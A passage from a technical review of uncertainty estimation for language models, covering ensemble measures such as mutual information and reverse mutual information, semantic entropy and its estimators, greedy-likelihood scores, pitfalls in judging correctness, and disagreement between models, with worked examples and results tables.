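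For the English–German system, joint-sequence RMI did worse than chance, although it had been the best score in the original test. Vazhentsev and colleagues weighted the beam texts by their length-normalized probabilities, whereas the original test used a temperature of 10. Their models also shared all their pretraining, which probably made them more alike than the original models. With token-level averaging, MI, EPKL and RMI had equal chain-rule scores, to two decimals, in all eight translation tests. Small disagreements between the models would explain this, because MI and RMI are then nearly equal and EPKL is about twice as large.

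The score of 0.86 for chain-rule RMI with sequence-level averaging does not show which kind of averaging is better. The mean entropy of the members does not involve the averaged prediction, so it should be the same under both kinds if the texts and weights are the same. Yet its AUROC for detecting shuffled sentences was 0.58 in the token-level results and 0.22 in the sequence-level ones, so the two sets of results must differ in more than the formula for the average. On the English–Russian system, sequence-level RMI also did worse than chance, while total uncertainty detected French well.

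The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's internal representation lies from the average of the training data, adjusted for how widely that data spreads in each direction. Vazhentsev and colleagues computed it from the encoder, the part of the network that reads the input, so the score is unaffected when the model confidently copies an unfamiliar sentence into its output. It had the highest AUROC on all four kinds of unfamiliar input to the English–German system. It took 152 seconds in their timing test, compared with 834 for ordinary scores from one model and 9,533 for the ensemble. However, it requires access to training data and measures how unfamiliar the input is rather than how uncertain the output is.

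Neither MI nor RMI was consistently better in the summarization experiments either. With models trained to summarize film reviews, MI detected emails as unfamiliar input with an AUROC of 0.68 and RMI with 0.29, using chain-rule estimates and token-level averaging. Both scored 0.10 when the unfamiliar input was news articles. The Mahalanobis distance reached 1.00 in both cases.

### Benchmarks and software

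Some later work on translation used ensembles without testing RMI. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of realistic changes in data, including English–Russian translation of news and Reddit comments. An ensemble of three models distinguished the two kinds of text with an AUROC of 0.801, compared with an average of 0.792 for its individual members. The score was the mean surprise of five texts from beam search, a measure of total uncertainty. According to Yandex Research's *Outcomes of the Shifts Challenge*, the 2021 competition on this benchmark had no winner in translation because no entry beat the baseline. Fathullah and colleagues, whose distilled translation models were discussed earlier, mention EPKL and RMI but used only entropy and MI for simplicity.

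Malinin and colleagues compared the epistemic measures on weather data, where each prediction is a single precipitation class and no sampling is needed. For detecting unfamiliar climates and seasons, MI, EPKL and RMI had AUROCs of 0.834, 0.836 and 0.837, compared with 0.668 for entropy. Total uncertainty was again better at finding errors. The similarity of the three epistemic scores suggests that RMI itself has little advantage when there is no copying and all the measures can be computed exactly.

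*LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software library for measuring uncertainty in text generation, can compute the ensemble measures and lists their computation and memory requirements as high. Its *Source code for lm_polygraph.utils.ensemble_utils.ensemble_sample* calculates MI, EPKL and RMI at every step under both kinds of averaging. For EPKL with sequence-level averaging, it uses the same formula as Malinin and Gales, which is correct only when the average weights the ensemble members equally. The code returns these measures only for encoder–decoder models, such as translation systems. According to a comment in the code, support for GPT-style models still has to be added.

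The prediction rejection ratio has become more widely used than RMI. *LM-Polygraph* uses it to compare uncertainty scores from single models, as do *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) and *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025), which corrects such scores for the influence of text length. *LM-Polygraph* tested the language model Vicuna 7B on German-to-English translation and measured quality with ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with a reference. Mean token entropy scored 0.44 and perplexity 0.41, so the large advantage of joint-sequence over chain-rule entropy in the original translation tests did not recur with this model.

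## Uncertainty from samples of a single large language model

Few researchers can afford to train an ensemble of large language models, so most now sample several answers from a single model. The samples show how much that model's answers vary, but not how other plausible models would have answered.

### The missing half of the total

The given-model measure suits this situation because the deployed model is the first argument of its cross-entropy. *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (Aichberger, Schweighofer et al., 2024) applies the measure to whole answers. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the deployed model's answers plus the expected KL divergence from that model to others that fit the training data. Sampling from the deployed model is enough to estimate the entropy, but estimating the divergence requires other models. The paper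 leaves estimating the divergence to future work, and most other researchers also use only the entropy.

A deployed model's entropy can be very small when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.99 that the Royalists won at Naseby. Half of the other plausible models agree, and the other half give a probability of 0.99 that the Parliamentarians won. The deployed model's entropy is 0.056 nats and its expected divergence from the other models is 2.252 nats, so the entropy is only about 2 per cent of the total.

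*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore limits its claims to confabulations, its term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, in some samples and KRAS G12D in others. Entropy can detect this variation, but it cannot detect a misconception that the model learned from its training data and repeats every time.

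### Predictive entropy

The simplest score is the joint-sequence estimate of one model's entropy, which this literature calls predictive entropy. It is the average surprise of several sampled answers, often ten. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) tested the estimate on artificial distributions over four-token texts with a vocabulary of 20 tokens. Only 160,000 such texts are possible, so the true entropy could be computed. The estimates varied considerably even with several samples, and they varied more when the samples were drawn at a lower temperature and had to be reweighted.

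Sampling at a different temperature without reweighting estimates a quantity other than the model's entropy. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.988 and 0.012. Averaging the samples' surprise under the original probabilities then gives 0.132 nats, although the entropy is 0.325. Such a score may still rank questions well. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) found that 0.5 was the best temperature for detecting wrong answers to trivia questions, because lower temperatures made the samples too similar and higher ones made them less accurate.

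Predictive entropy also counts differences in wording. A model that alternates between "Paris" and "It's Paris" has high entropy even though it always gives the same answer.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues addressed this by computing entropy over meanings. They sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and add up the probabilities in each group. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which they test with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that predicts whether one text implies another. When the researchers labelled 300 generated answers by hand, the classifier was right for 92.7 per cent on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5 per cent on CoQA, whose questions come with a passage to read.

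In their example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy over these three answers is 0.943 nats. Merging the first two, which mean the same thing, gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a semantic entropy of 0.325 nats.

The cross-entropy split carries over to these groups, or clusters. If p(c) is the total probability of the texts in cluster c, then

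(1/M) Σₘ CE(p_g(c); pₘ(c)) = H(p_g(c)) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(p_g(c) || pₘ(c))

Semantic entropy is the first term on the right, as Aichberger and colleagues pointed out in their paper on diverse generation. Clustering also affects the second term. Suppose another model gives "Paris" 0.1, "It's Paris" 0.8 and "London" 0.1. The KL divergence from the first model to this one is 0.527 nats over texts and zero over meanings, since the models differ only in wording. Grouping outcomes can never increase a KL divergence, so a large divergence between clusters reflects a difference in the meaning of the answers.

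Clustering does not help when several different answers are correct. Park and Cho, in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, give the example of a question that asks for one way to measure the Hubble constant, the expansion rate of the universe. Exploding stars and gravitational lenses are both correct answers, but they belong to different clusters.

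### Estimating the probability of a meaning

The first formula for semantic entropy, by Kuhn and colleagues, averages −log p(c) over the clusters found, counting each cluster once. This gives a rare meaning the same weight as a common one, although they describe the formula as unbiased. In the capital of France example, the formula gives (0.105 + 2.303)/2 = 1.204 nats instead of 0.325.

In their paper on diverse generation, Aichberger and colleagues call this estimator improper, on the grounds that one can sample texts but not clusters. Strictly, the cluster of a randomly sampled text is a random draw from the cluster distribution. The difficulty is that its probability is unknown and that the formula drops the repetitions. Their replacement estimates each cluster's probability first and then weights the clusters by it:

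H ≈ −Σ p̂(c) log p̂(c)

There are two common ways to obtain p̂(c). The first is to take the share of samples that fall in the cluster. Farquhar and colleagues call the resulting entropy estimate discrete semantic entropy, and it can be computed even if a service hides its model's probabilities. The second is to add up the probabilities of the sampled texts in each cluster and divide by the sum for all clusters. This method should count each distinct text only once. Otherwise, it gives likely texts too much weight, because they appear more often and each appearance also adds a higher probability. In the example, the estimate for Paris would approach 0.976 instead of 0.9 as the number of samples grows.

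### Early results

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT models, an open family from 2022, with up to 30 billion parameters, and sampled ten answers per question. For the largest model, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the clusters scored 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the model's answers to a question had an average of 3.89 different meanings when it was wrong and 1.89 when it was right.

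Farquhar and colleagues extended the test to six LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and to five datasets of questions and mathematical word problems. With ten sampled answers, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the length-normalised entropy of the texts and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The discrete version of semantic entropy performed about as well as the one that uses probabilities.

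They also applied discrete semantic entropy to biographies of 21 people written by GPT-4. Because sampled paragraphs would differ mostly in which facts they mention, they split each biography into factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. They scored each claim's uncertainty as the average semantic entropy over its questions. This score detected false claims better than asking the model directly whether the claims were true.

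Clustering can cause errors. LLaMA 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The algorithm treated these answers as having different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation.

### Searching for different meanings

Ten random samples may all repeat the most likely answer. Semantically diverse language generation (SDLG), the method of Aichberger and colleagues, searches for alternatives deliberately:

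1. Generate a first answer.
2. Give the NLI model two copies of this answer, and compute how its input would have to change for the model to judge that they contradict each other.
3. Score every possible replacement of one token by another. The score averages how much the original token matters to the meaning, how well the replacement moves the meaning towards a contradiction, and how probable the language model finds the replacement at that point.
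4. Make the replacement with the highest score, discard everything after it, and let the language model write the rest.
5. Return to the first answer and repeat with the next replacement on the list.

The resulting texts overrepresent unusual meanings, so each one needs a weight. Suppose the replacement is at step l. Ordinary sampling would choose this token with probability p(yₗ | cₗ), where cₗ stands for the tokens before it, but SDLG always chooses it. Its sampling distribution q is therefore

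q(y) = p(y) / p(yₗ | cₗ)

The importance weight p(y)/q(y) equals p(yₗ | cₗ), the probability of the new token. For example, if a model begins its answer with "Paris" with probability 0.9 and "London" with probability 0.1, two ordinary samples will both begin with "Paris" 81 per cent of the time, giving an estimated entropy of zero. SDLG produces one answer beginning with "Paris" and one beginning with "London". If their weights are 1 and 0.1, dividing by the sum gives 0.909 and 0.091. The estimated entropy is then 0.305 nats, close to the true 0.325, whereas equal weights would give 0.693.

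The correction is generally only approximate. Texts that require a low-ranked replacement may have no chance of appearing, an objection that also applies to beam search. The formula also treats the first answer as a random sample, but Aichberger and colleagues used beam search to generate it in their experiments.

They compared the methods on OPT models with ten texts per question. TruthfulQA is the set of questions that invite false answers. The AUROC values for the 30-billion-parameter model were:

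| Score | TruthfulQA | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.542 | 0.698 | 0.812 |
| Semantic entropy, first formula | 0.438 | 0.745 | 0.817 |
| Semantic entropy, weighted clusters | 0.864 | 0.767 | 0.831 |
| Semantic entropy, weighted clusters, SDLG | 0.927 | 0.768 | 0.840 |

Most of the improvement came from the better formula, not from the new sampling method. On CoQA, SDLG found 74 per cent more clusters than ordinary sampling after ten texts, but the AUROC hardly changed. SDLG reduced computation by at least 15 to 33 per cent, depending on the dataset, because it reuses the beginning of the first answer.

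### Steering every token

Park and Cho, whose paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025 and is on OpenReview, proposed another way to estimate semantic entropy from few samples. Their sampler lowers the probability of each next token that would bring the text closer in meaning to an earlier sample:

log q(yₗ | cₗ) = log p(yₗ | cₗ) − λ × (similarity to the closest earlier sample) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An NLI model, briefly fine-tuned on unfinished texts, measures the similarity. Each sampled text's weight is the ratio p(y)/q(y) divided by the sum of these ratios over all the samples. If the penalty changes the probabilities of "Paris" and "London" from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, their ratios are 1.8 and 0.2. One sample of each then gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and therefore the correct entropy. Unlike SDLG, this method can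 sample any text, as long as the sampler can draw from the whole vocabulary.

Weighting can make an estimate noisier, so Park and Cho add a control variate, which is a correction based on a second quantity that varies with the estimate. They take each text's surprise minus the weighted mean surprise, average these differences using the same weights, and subtract a multiple of that average from the estimate. But the average is always zero, because the differences are measured from the weighted mean itself, so the formula as printed leaves the estimate unchanged. A working control variate would need the mean surprise from another source, such as earlier samples.

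The AUROC values below are for Llama 3 8B Instruct with 16 texts per question. AmbigQA contains ambiguous questions with several answers.

| Sampling method | CoQA | TriviaQA | AmbigQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| SDLG | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Steered sampling | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The standard deviations were 0.02 to 0.05, so several of these differences are uncertain. Park and Cho also had to adapt SDLG to models whose tokens differ from the NLI model's, which may have weakened the method. Steered sampling has to generate its texts one after another, while ordinary sampling can generate them in parallel.

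### Allowing for meanings that never appeared

Even a weighted estimate assigns zero probability to any meaning missing from the sample, so it tends to be too low however the texts were sampled. With two meanings of probability 0.9 and 0.1, discrete semantic entropy estimated from ten answers averages 0.267 nats, while the true value is 0.325, and the estimate is zero in 35 per cent of cases. An estimate from ten answers can never exceed log 10, or 2.303 nats.

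McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, correct this bias with methods from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If f₁ clusters contain only one of the n answers, the Good–Turing estimate of coverage is

C = 1 − f₁/n

Suppose ten answers fall into four clusters with 6, 2, 1 and 1 answers. Two clusters have a single answer, so the coverage is 0.8. The Chao–Shen estimator first multiplies each cluster's share of the answers by the coverage, which gives 0.48, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.08 and leaves 0.2 for unseen meanings. It then divides each cluster's contribution to the entropy by the probability that such a cluster would appear in the sample at all:

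H ≈ −Σ [C p̂(c) log (C p̂(c))] / [1 − (1 − C p̂(c))ⁿ]

A cluster with probability 0.08 appears in only 57 per cent of samples of ten answers, so the estimator increases its contribution to make up for similar clusters that the sample missed. The estimate rises from 1.089 to 1.423 nats.

McCabe and colleagues describe coverage as the share of all clusters that appear in the sample. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) defines it as the total probability of the classes that appear. The two definitions give the same value if all clusters are equally likely. In the example, the first definition implies five clusters, since 4/0.8 = 5, but under the second, many rare meanings could share the missing 20 per cent of the probability.

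Their own "hybrid" estimator also calculates an approximate number of clusters from the NLI model's entailment probabilities for all pairs of answers. It uses the larger of this number and the Good–Turing one, or only the former if every answer has a different meaning. They tested five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. The table gives the mean squared error for Llama 3.1 8B with ten answers, compared with semantic entropy from 100 answers:

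| Dataset | No correction | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| POTATO, questions with many right answers | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| BioASQ, biomedical questions | 1.68 | 1.06 | 0.80 |

The hybrid estimator had the lowest error for all five models on all four datasets. The 100-answer reference is an estimate and may also be too low when many meanings are possible.

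The hybrid estimator also detected wrong answers better than the other entropy estimates. However, two estimates of the number of clusters ranked higher, alongside kernel language entropy, a more complex method. A score that ignores how the probability is divided among the clusters can therefore detect errors better than entropy.

### The probability of the most likely text

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, Aichberger and colleagues avoid the sampling problem by changing the measure. As in the given-model measure, the deployed model produces a text and a plausible true model scores it. Using surprise as the score leads to cross-entropy, but they use the zero-one score, which is 0 if the text is the true model's most likely text and 1 otherwise.

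Let y* be the deployed model's most likely text, and let yₘ* be that of model m. A text from the deployed model matches yₘ* with probability p_g(yₘ*), so the expected score is 1 − p_g(yₘ*). Averaging over the plausible models and splitting the result gives

1 − (1/M) Σₘ p_g(yₘ*) = [1 − p_g(y*)] + [p_g(y*) − (1/M) Σₘ p_g(yₘ*)]

The first bracket is the aleatoric part, and the second is the epistemic part. The epistemic part is never negative, because no text has a higher probability under the deployed model than y*. Suppose the deployed model gives y* a probability of 0.9 and the only other answer 0.1, and the other answer is the most probable one under half of the plausible models. The total is then 0.5, of which 0.1 is aleatoric and 0.4 epistemic.

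Aichberger and colleagues again keep only the aleatoric part, so a confidently wrong model still appears certain. They replace 1 − p_g(y*) with −log p_g(y*), which ranks questions in the same order and is easier to compute for long texts. This quantity, the min-entropy, is never larger than the entropy.

Finding the most likely text would require searching an enormous number of possibilities. G-NLL, for greedy negative log-likelihood, instead takes the most probable token at every step and adds up the surprise:

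G-NLL = −Σₗ log max p(yₗ | cₗ)

G-NLL equals the surprise of the most likely text if greedy decoding finds that text, and is too high otherwise. For example, suppose a model's output starts with A with probability 0.6, followed by one of ten equally likely endings, or with B with probability 0.4, followed by the one possible ending. The greedy text starts with A and has a probability of 0.06, so G-NLL is 2.81 nats. The most likely text starts with B and has a surprise of 0.92 nats.

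Aichberger and colleagues also compare how many random samples each measure needs. Let P be the total probability of all texts whose log-probability is within ε of the maximum. Sampling (1/P) log (1/δ) texts is enough to find one of them with probability 1 − δ. This is about 15 texts if P is 0.2 and δ is 0.05. Their corresponding bound for entropy is R²/(2ε²) × log (2/δ), where R is the range of the log-probabilities. With the same δ, this is about 2,950 texts if R is 20 nats and ε is 0.5.

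Both figures are upper limits, so entropy may need far fewer samples in practice. For long answers P can also be tiny, which makes random sampling a poor way to find the most likely text. The evidence for greedy decoding comes from experiments, because the theorem doesn't cover it. In the small artificial distributions, the greedy text was usually the most likely one or close to it.

The main comparison covered six models: pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B. The questions came from TriviaQA, the search queries of NQ-Open and the elementary mathematics problems of SVAMP. G-NLL used one text and the other scores used ten. The first four columns give AUROC values for the instruction-tuned Llama models, with a language model judging whether the answers were correct:

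| Score | 8B, phrases | 8B, sentences | 70B, phrases | 70B, sentences | Average of all 18 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.676 | 0.551 | 0.681 | 0.555 | 0.677 |
| Predictive entropy, length-normalised | 0.697 | 0.548 | 0.698 | 0.557 | 0.689 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.704 | 0.599 | 0.703 | 0.568 | 0.690 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 0.709 | 0.601 | 0.709 | 0.595 | 0.703 |
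| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.694 | 0.609 | 0.699 | 0.600 | 0.707 |
| G-NLL | 0.722 | 0.615 | 0.699 | 0.562 | 0.721 |

G-NLL came first in 13 of the 18 settings, but semantic entropy did better in all three settings with the instruction-tuned 70B model, which is the closest of the six to the models that people use as assistants. G-NLL also doesn't account for meaning. For the model that says "Paris" with probability 0.5 and "It's Paris" with probability 0.4, G-NLL is 0.693 nats, although the probability of the shared meaning is 0.9. Using the most likely meaning instead would require generating several texts, which would remove most of the reduction in computation.

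### The case against length normalisation

Dividing a text's surprise by its number of tokens makes the result depend on length as well as probability. Suppose a model answers with a single token of probability 0.5, so the surprise is 0.693 nats. If the same token appears in a ten-token sentence whose other tokens are certain, the surprise is still 0.693 nats, but the normalised value falls to 0.069. The sentence appears less uncertain, although the model is just as unsure of the fact. For this reason, Aichberger and colleagues do not normalise G-NLL.

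Kuhn and colleagues interpret normalisation as assuming that expected uncertainty does not depend on length. Normalisation made a large difference on CoQA, whose reference answers vary in length, and none on TriviaQA, whose answers are short. In the G-NLL comparison above, it raised the average AUROC of both predictive and semantic entropy by about 0.01. The argument against normalisation is therefore stronger for the probability of one best text than for scores that average over texts of different lengths.

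### How the test of correctness changes the ranking

All these AUROC values depend on how answers are judged to be wrong. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) shows that common methods of judging answers disagree with each other and that this can change which uncertainty score ranks first. All three researchers who proposed G-NLL worked on the paper.

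Many studies count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L overlap with a reference exceeds a threshold. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" shares one of its six words. The overlap score is 2/7, or 0.286, so a threshold of 0.3 marks the answer as wrong. This test tends to mark long answers as wrong, so any uncertainty score that increases with length appears to detect errors.

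Random mistakes in the labels do less damage to a ranking. If each label is wrong with probability r, independently of the answer, Ielanskyi and colleagues give

AUROC with noise = (1 − 2r) × true AUROC + r

With r = 0.1, a value of 0.8 becomes 0.74 and 0.7 becomes 0.66, so the order stays the same. This formula assumes that right and wrong answers are equally common. If 90 per cent of the answers are right, the same noise lowers 0.8 to about 0.65 but still preserves the order. Systematic mistakes, such as marking long answers as wrong, can reverse the order.

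To measure how much freedom this gives a researcher, Ielanskyi and colleagues chose the most favourable test of correctness for each score. They compared the results with an average over several language-model judges. The table shows how often each score was among the best three on question-answering datasets:

| Score | Average of several judges | Most favourable test |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0% | 19% |
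| Semantic entropy | 13% | 33% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56% | 67% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| G-NLL | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |

Answer length alone did better than unnormalised semantic entropy in both columns. G-NLL also tends to increase with length, which may explain part of its advantage when correctness is judged by word overlap. On the short answers in the G-NLL comparison, G-NLL's average lead over the best sampling method was 0.013 when correctness was judged by word overlap and 0.005 when it was judged by a language model.

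A language model judge's verdict can change with the prompt, the model used as judge or a repeated run. With one judge, the standard deviation of a measured AUROC reached 0.04, which is larger than the difference between many methods. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing the AUROC separately for several judges and prompts and averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten added little benefit.

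They also suggest tasks with exact checks, such as programs that must pass tests or texts that must satisfy stated constraints. On these tasks, simple scores were often competitive, and G-NLL did well on code. No score was best everywhere. The researchers conclude that length normalisation is harmful except for detecting inputs with shuffled words, but this fits poorly with their question-answering results, where length-normalised semantic entropy was among the best three scores more often than any other when several judges decided correctness.

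## Estimating disagreement between large language models

The given-model measure adds the deployed model's entropy to its expected KL divergence from other plausible models. Single-model methods leave out the divergence, although one can estimate it from the same texts as the entropy:

(1/M) Σₘ KL(p_g || pₘ) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ [log p_g(yₛ) − (1/M) Σₘ log pₘ(yₛ)]

The deployed model g generates the S texts by ordinary sampling, and the M other models only score them. RMI has the same sampling advantage for an ensemble. With S = 10 and M = 4, the estimate takes 10 generations and 40 scoring passes.

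Suppose two other models score a deployed model's answers to the question about Naseby:

| Answer | Deployed model | Model 1 | Model 2 | Surprise under the deployed model | Mean surprise under the others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royalists | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 1.263 | 1.158 |
| Parliamentarians | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.303 | 0.857 | −1.445 |

Weighting the last three columns by the deployed model's probabilities gives an entropy of 0.325 nats, a total of 1.222 and a divergence of 0.897. Because the deployed model is not the average of the others, a single text can contribute a negative amount to the divergence, which cannot happen with RMI. The divergence is harder to estimate here than the total. With ten sampled answers, the standard error is 0.25 nats for the divergence and 0.04 for the total.

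The total is the average surprise of the deployed model's texts under the other models, which serve as scorers. One can therefore estimate it for a commercial model that returns only text, as long as the scoring models' probabilities are available. But splitting the total into its two parts also requires the deployed model's probabilities.

### Making the models comparable

Models from different developers usually divide text into tokens differently. One can convert the answer back to plain text and retokenize it for each scoring model. The surprise of the whole answer is then comparable between models, but the average per token is not: a total of 4 nats is 0.5 per token for a model that uses eight tokens and 0.4 for one that uses ten. Scoring only one token sequence also slightly underestimates the text's probability, because a model can often produce the same text through several sequences.

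The chain-rule estimate needs a shared vocabulary, because it compares full next-token distributions. *Transducing Language Models* (2026) describes a way to convert a model's distribution over tokens into one over other symbols. Computing a cross-entropy then requires only the probability of each symbol that actually comes next, which is faster to compute than the whole distribution. The method saves time by ignoring improbable alternatives. Lowering the threshold for ignoring them from 0.1 to 0.03 reduced GPT-2's cross-entropy from 1.24 to 1.15 bits per byte and the speed from 83 to 49 bytes per second.

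Many systems truncate a model's distribution so that the least likely tokens are never sampled. Truncating only the deployed model's distribution causes no problem if the formula uses the truncated, renormalized probabilities. Suppose the deployed model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and truncation removes the second. Another model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The KL divergence of the truncated distribution from the other model's is log (1/0.99) = 0.010 nats. Using the original 0.9 gives log (0.9/0.99) = −0.095 nats, but a KL divergence cannot be negative. If a scoring model's distribution is truncated, a single sampled answer that it excludes makes the estimate infinite.

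Differences in wording cause a larger problem. In the earlier example of "Paris" and "It's Paris", two models diverged over texts but not over meanings. Calculating the divergence over meanings requires knowing how the other model would phrase the answer, so that model has to generate texts too. The advantage of sampling from only one model is therefore greatest for multiple-choice questions and other tasks with a fixed form of answer.

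Even when their probabilities are comparable, a handful of models may represent the posterior badly. They may share errors, which comparing them cannot reveal. A weak model can also make a good one look uncertain. If the deployed model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 and the other model gives that answer and a wrong one 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.637 nats, entirely because of the other model's poor prediction.

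### Variants of one network

The alternative models that take the least compute to create are modified copies of the deployed one. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) trained five low-rank adapters with different random seeds for each of two models. Each adapted model gave one answer by greedy decoding, and the uncertainty score was the semantic entropy of the five answers. For detecting wrong answers on TriviaQA, the score's AUROC was 0.499 for Llama 3 8B and 0.498 for Gemma 3 27B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 0.598 and 0.500 respectively.

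This score is a form of MI. Greedy decoding takes a single answer from each adapted model, so each model's own entropy is zero and all the entropy of their average comes from disagreement. However, Taparia and colleagues weight each answer by the probability its model gave it, instead of weighting the models equally. If four models give the same answer with probability 0.9 each and the fifth gives a different answer with probability 0.3, the fifth answer's weight is 0.077 instead of 0.2.

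The poor results may also reflect a lack of variety among adapters. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small character-level models that shared a fraction f of their training before separating. Compared with models trained separately from the start, they lost a share of their disagreement given approximately by

0.857 × f^0.445

Models that separate halfway through training lose about 63 per cent of the disagreement found between independent models, and those that separate with a tenth of the training left lose about 82 per cent. Adapters trained from a checkpoint 62.5 per cent of the way through training had a quarter to a half of the disagreement of fully trained branches from the same checkpoint. Together, these figures imply that the adapters kept roughly 8 to 15 per cent of the disagreement between independent models. Larger adapters kept more, but even they kept less than half of the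 disagreement that full branches kept.

Dropout requires no further training. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) switches on dropout in a finished language model, runs it several times, computes MI for each next token and averages over the text, even for models that normally run without dropout. It is doubtful that randomly disabling units in such models produces other plausible models, so the score may measure sensitivity to damage instead of epistemic uncertainty. The average of next-token values is also not the MI of the whole text.

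Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, replace the other large models with small draft models, like those used in speculative decoding. Their target is also next-token MI. If q₁, …, q_K are the drafts' predictions, q̄ is their mean and p̄ is the averaged prediction of the large models, the estimate is

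(1/K) Σₖ KL(qₖ || p̄) = (1/K) Σₖ KL(qₖ || q̄) + KL(q̄ || p̄)

The first term on the right is the disagreement among the drafts, and the second is the distance between their average and the large models' average. Another distilled model approximates p̄. The estimate equals MI only if the drafts behave like samples from the large model's posterior. If all the large models assigned an answer probability 0.99 and all the drafts assigned it 0.7, the estimate would be 0.778 nats, although the large models' MI would be zero.

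Park and colleagues trained the draft models on separate parts of a dataset that Llama 3.1 8B had generated for GSM8K. They compared the estimates with the mutual information of copies of that model with random noise in their weights, so the reference was itself a simulated posterior. Training reduced the typical error from 0.327 to 0.204 but did not improve the detection of wrong answers. The AUROC was 0.784 with trained drafts, 0.785 with untrained ones and 0.782 for TokUR, which perturbs the large model directly. Six drafts with 3 billion parameters each took slightly more computation than TokUR's three passes through the 8-billion-parameter model. Drafts with 1 billion parameters reduced the computation by 42 per cent, with an AUROC of 0.778.

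### Independently trained models

Among measurements on large language models, the one closest to RMI also comes from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues. They call it geometric spread. It is the average KL divergence to the members from their geometric average, which one obtains by averaging their log-probabilities and rescaling the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. If p_G is this average, then

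RMI = geometric spread + KL(p̄ || p_G)

For the earlier members, with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the geometric average is (0.75, 0.25). The spread of 0.112 nats and the other term of 0.006 nats add up to the RMI of 0.118 nats. The spread cannot exceed the RMI, because the geometric average has the smallest mean divergence to the members of any distribution.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this spread on recent web pages for 72 comparisons of public models and found that it falls as models grow. They also ranked contexts by how far a model's prediction was from that of a much larger reference model. For the larger public models, disagreement between models predicted this distance better than a single model's entropy did. These results support measuring disagreement, but they concern next tokens in existing text, not answers that a model has generated.

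In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) score whole answers with a second model. Their cross-model perplexity is the exponential of the answer's mean surprise per token under that model. Its logarithm is a length-normalised estimate of the given-model total, based on one answer and one reference model. They generate the answer by greedy decoding rather than random sampling, and they subtract nothing to isolate the epistemic part. Their other score, cross-model entropy, is the second model's mean next-token entropy along the answer, not a cross-entropy.

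They tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own entropy. Individual pairs varied widely:

| Task | Answering model | Scoring model | Own entropy | Own perplexity | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | OLMo 7B | Qwen 7B | 0.503 | 0.599 | 0.896 | 0.697 |
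| TriviaQA with context | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B | 0.859 | 0.885 | 0.772 | 0.875 |
| TriviaQA without context | Llama 1B | Llama 3 8B | 0.840 | 0.851 | 0.938 | 0.814 |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | 0.658 | 0.542 | 0.704 | 0.675 |

The second model helped most on multiple-choice questions, where differences in wording cannot interfere. On MMLU, the AUROC had almost no correlation with how much more accurate the second model was, so the method does not just require a better model. Letting the second model write its own answer and comparing the two answers worked better, but took 10 to 100 times as much computation.

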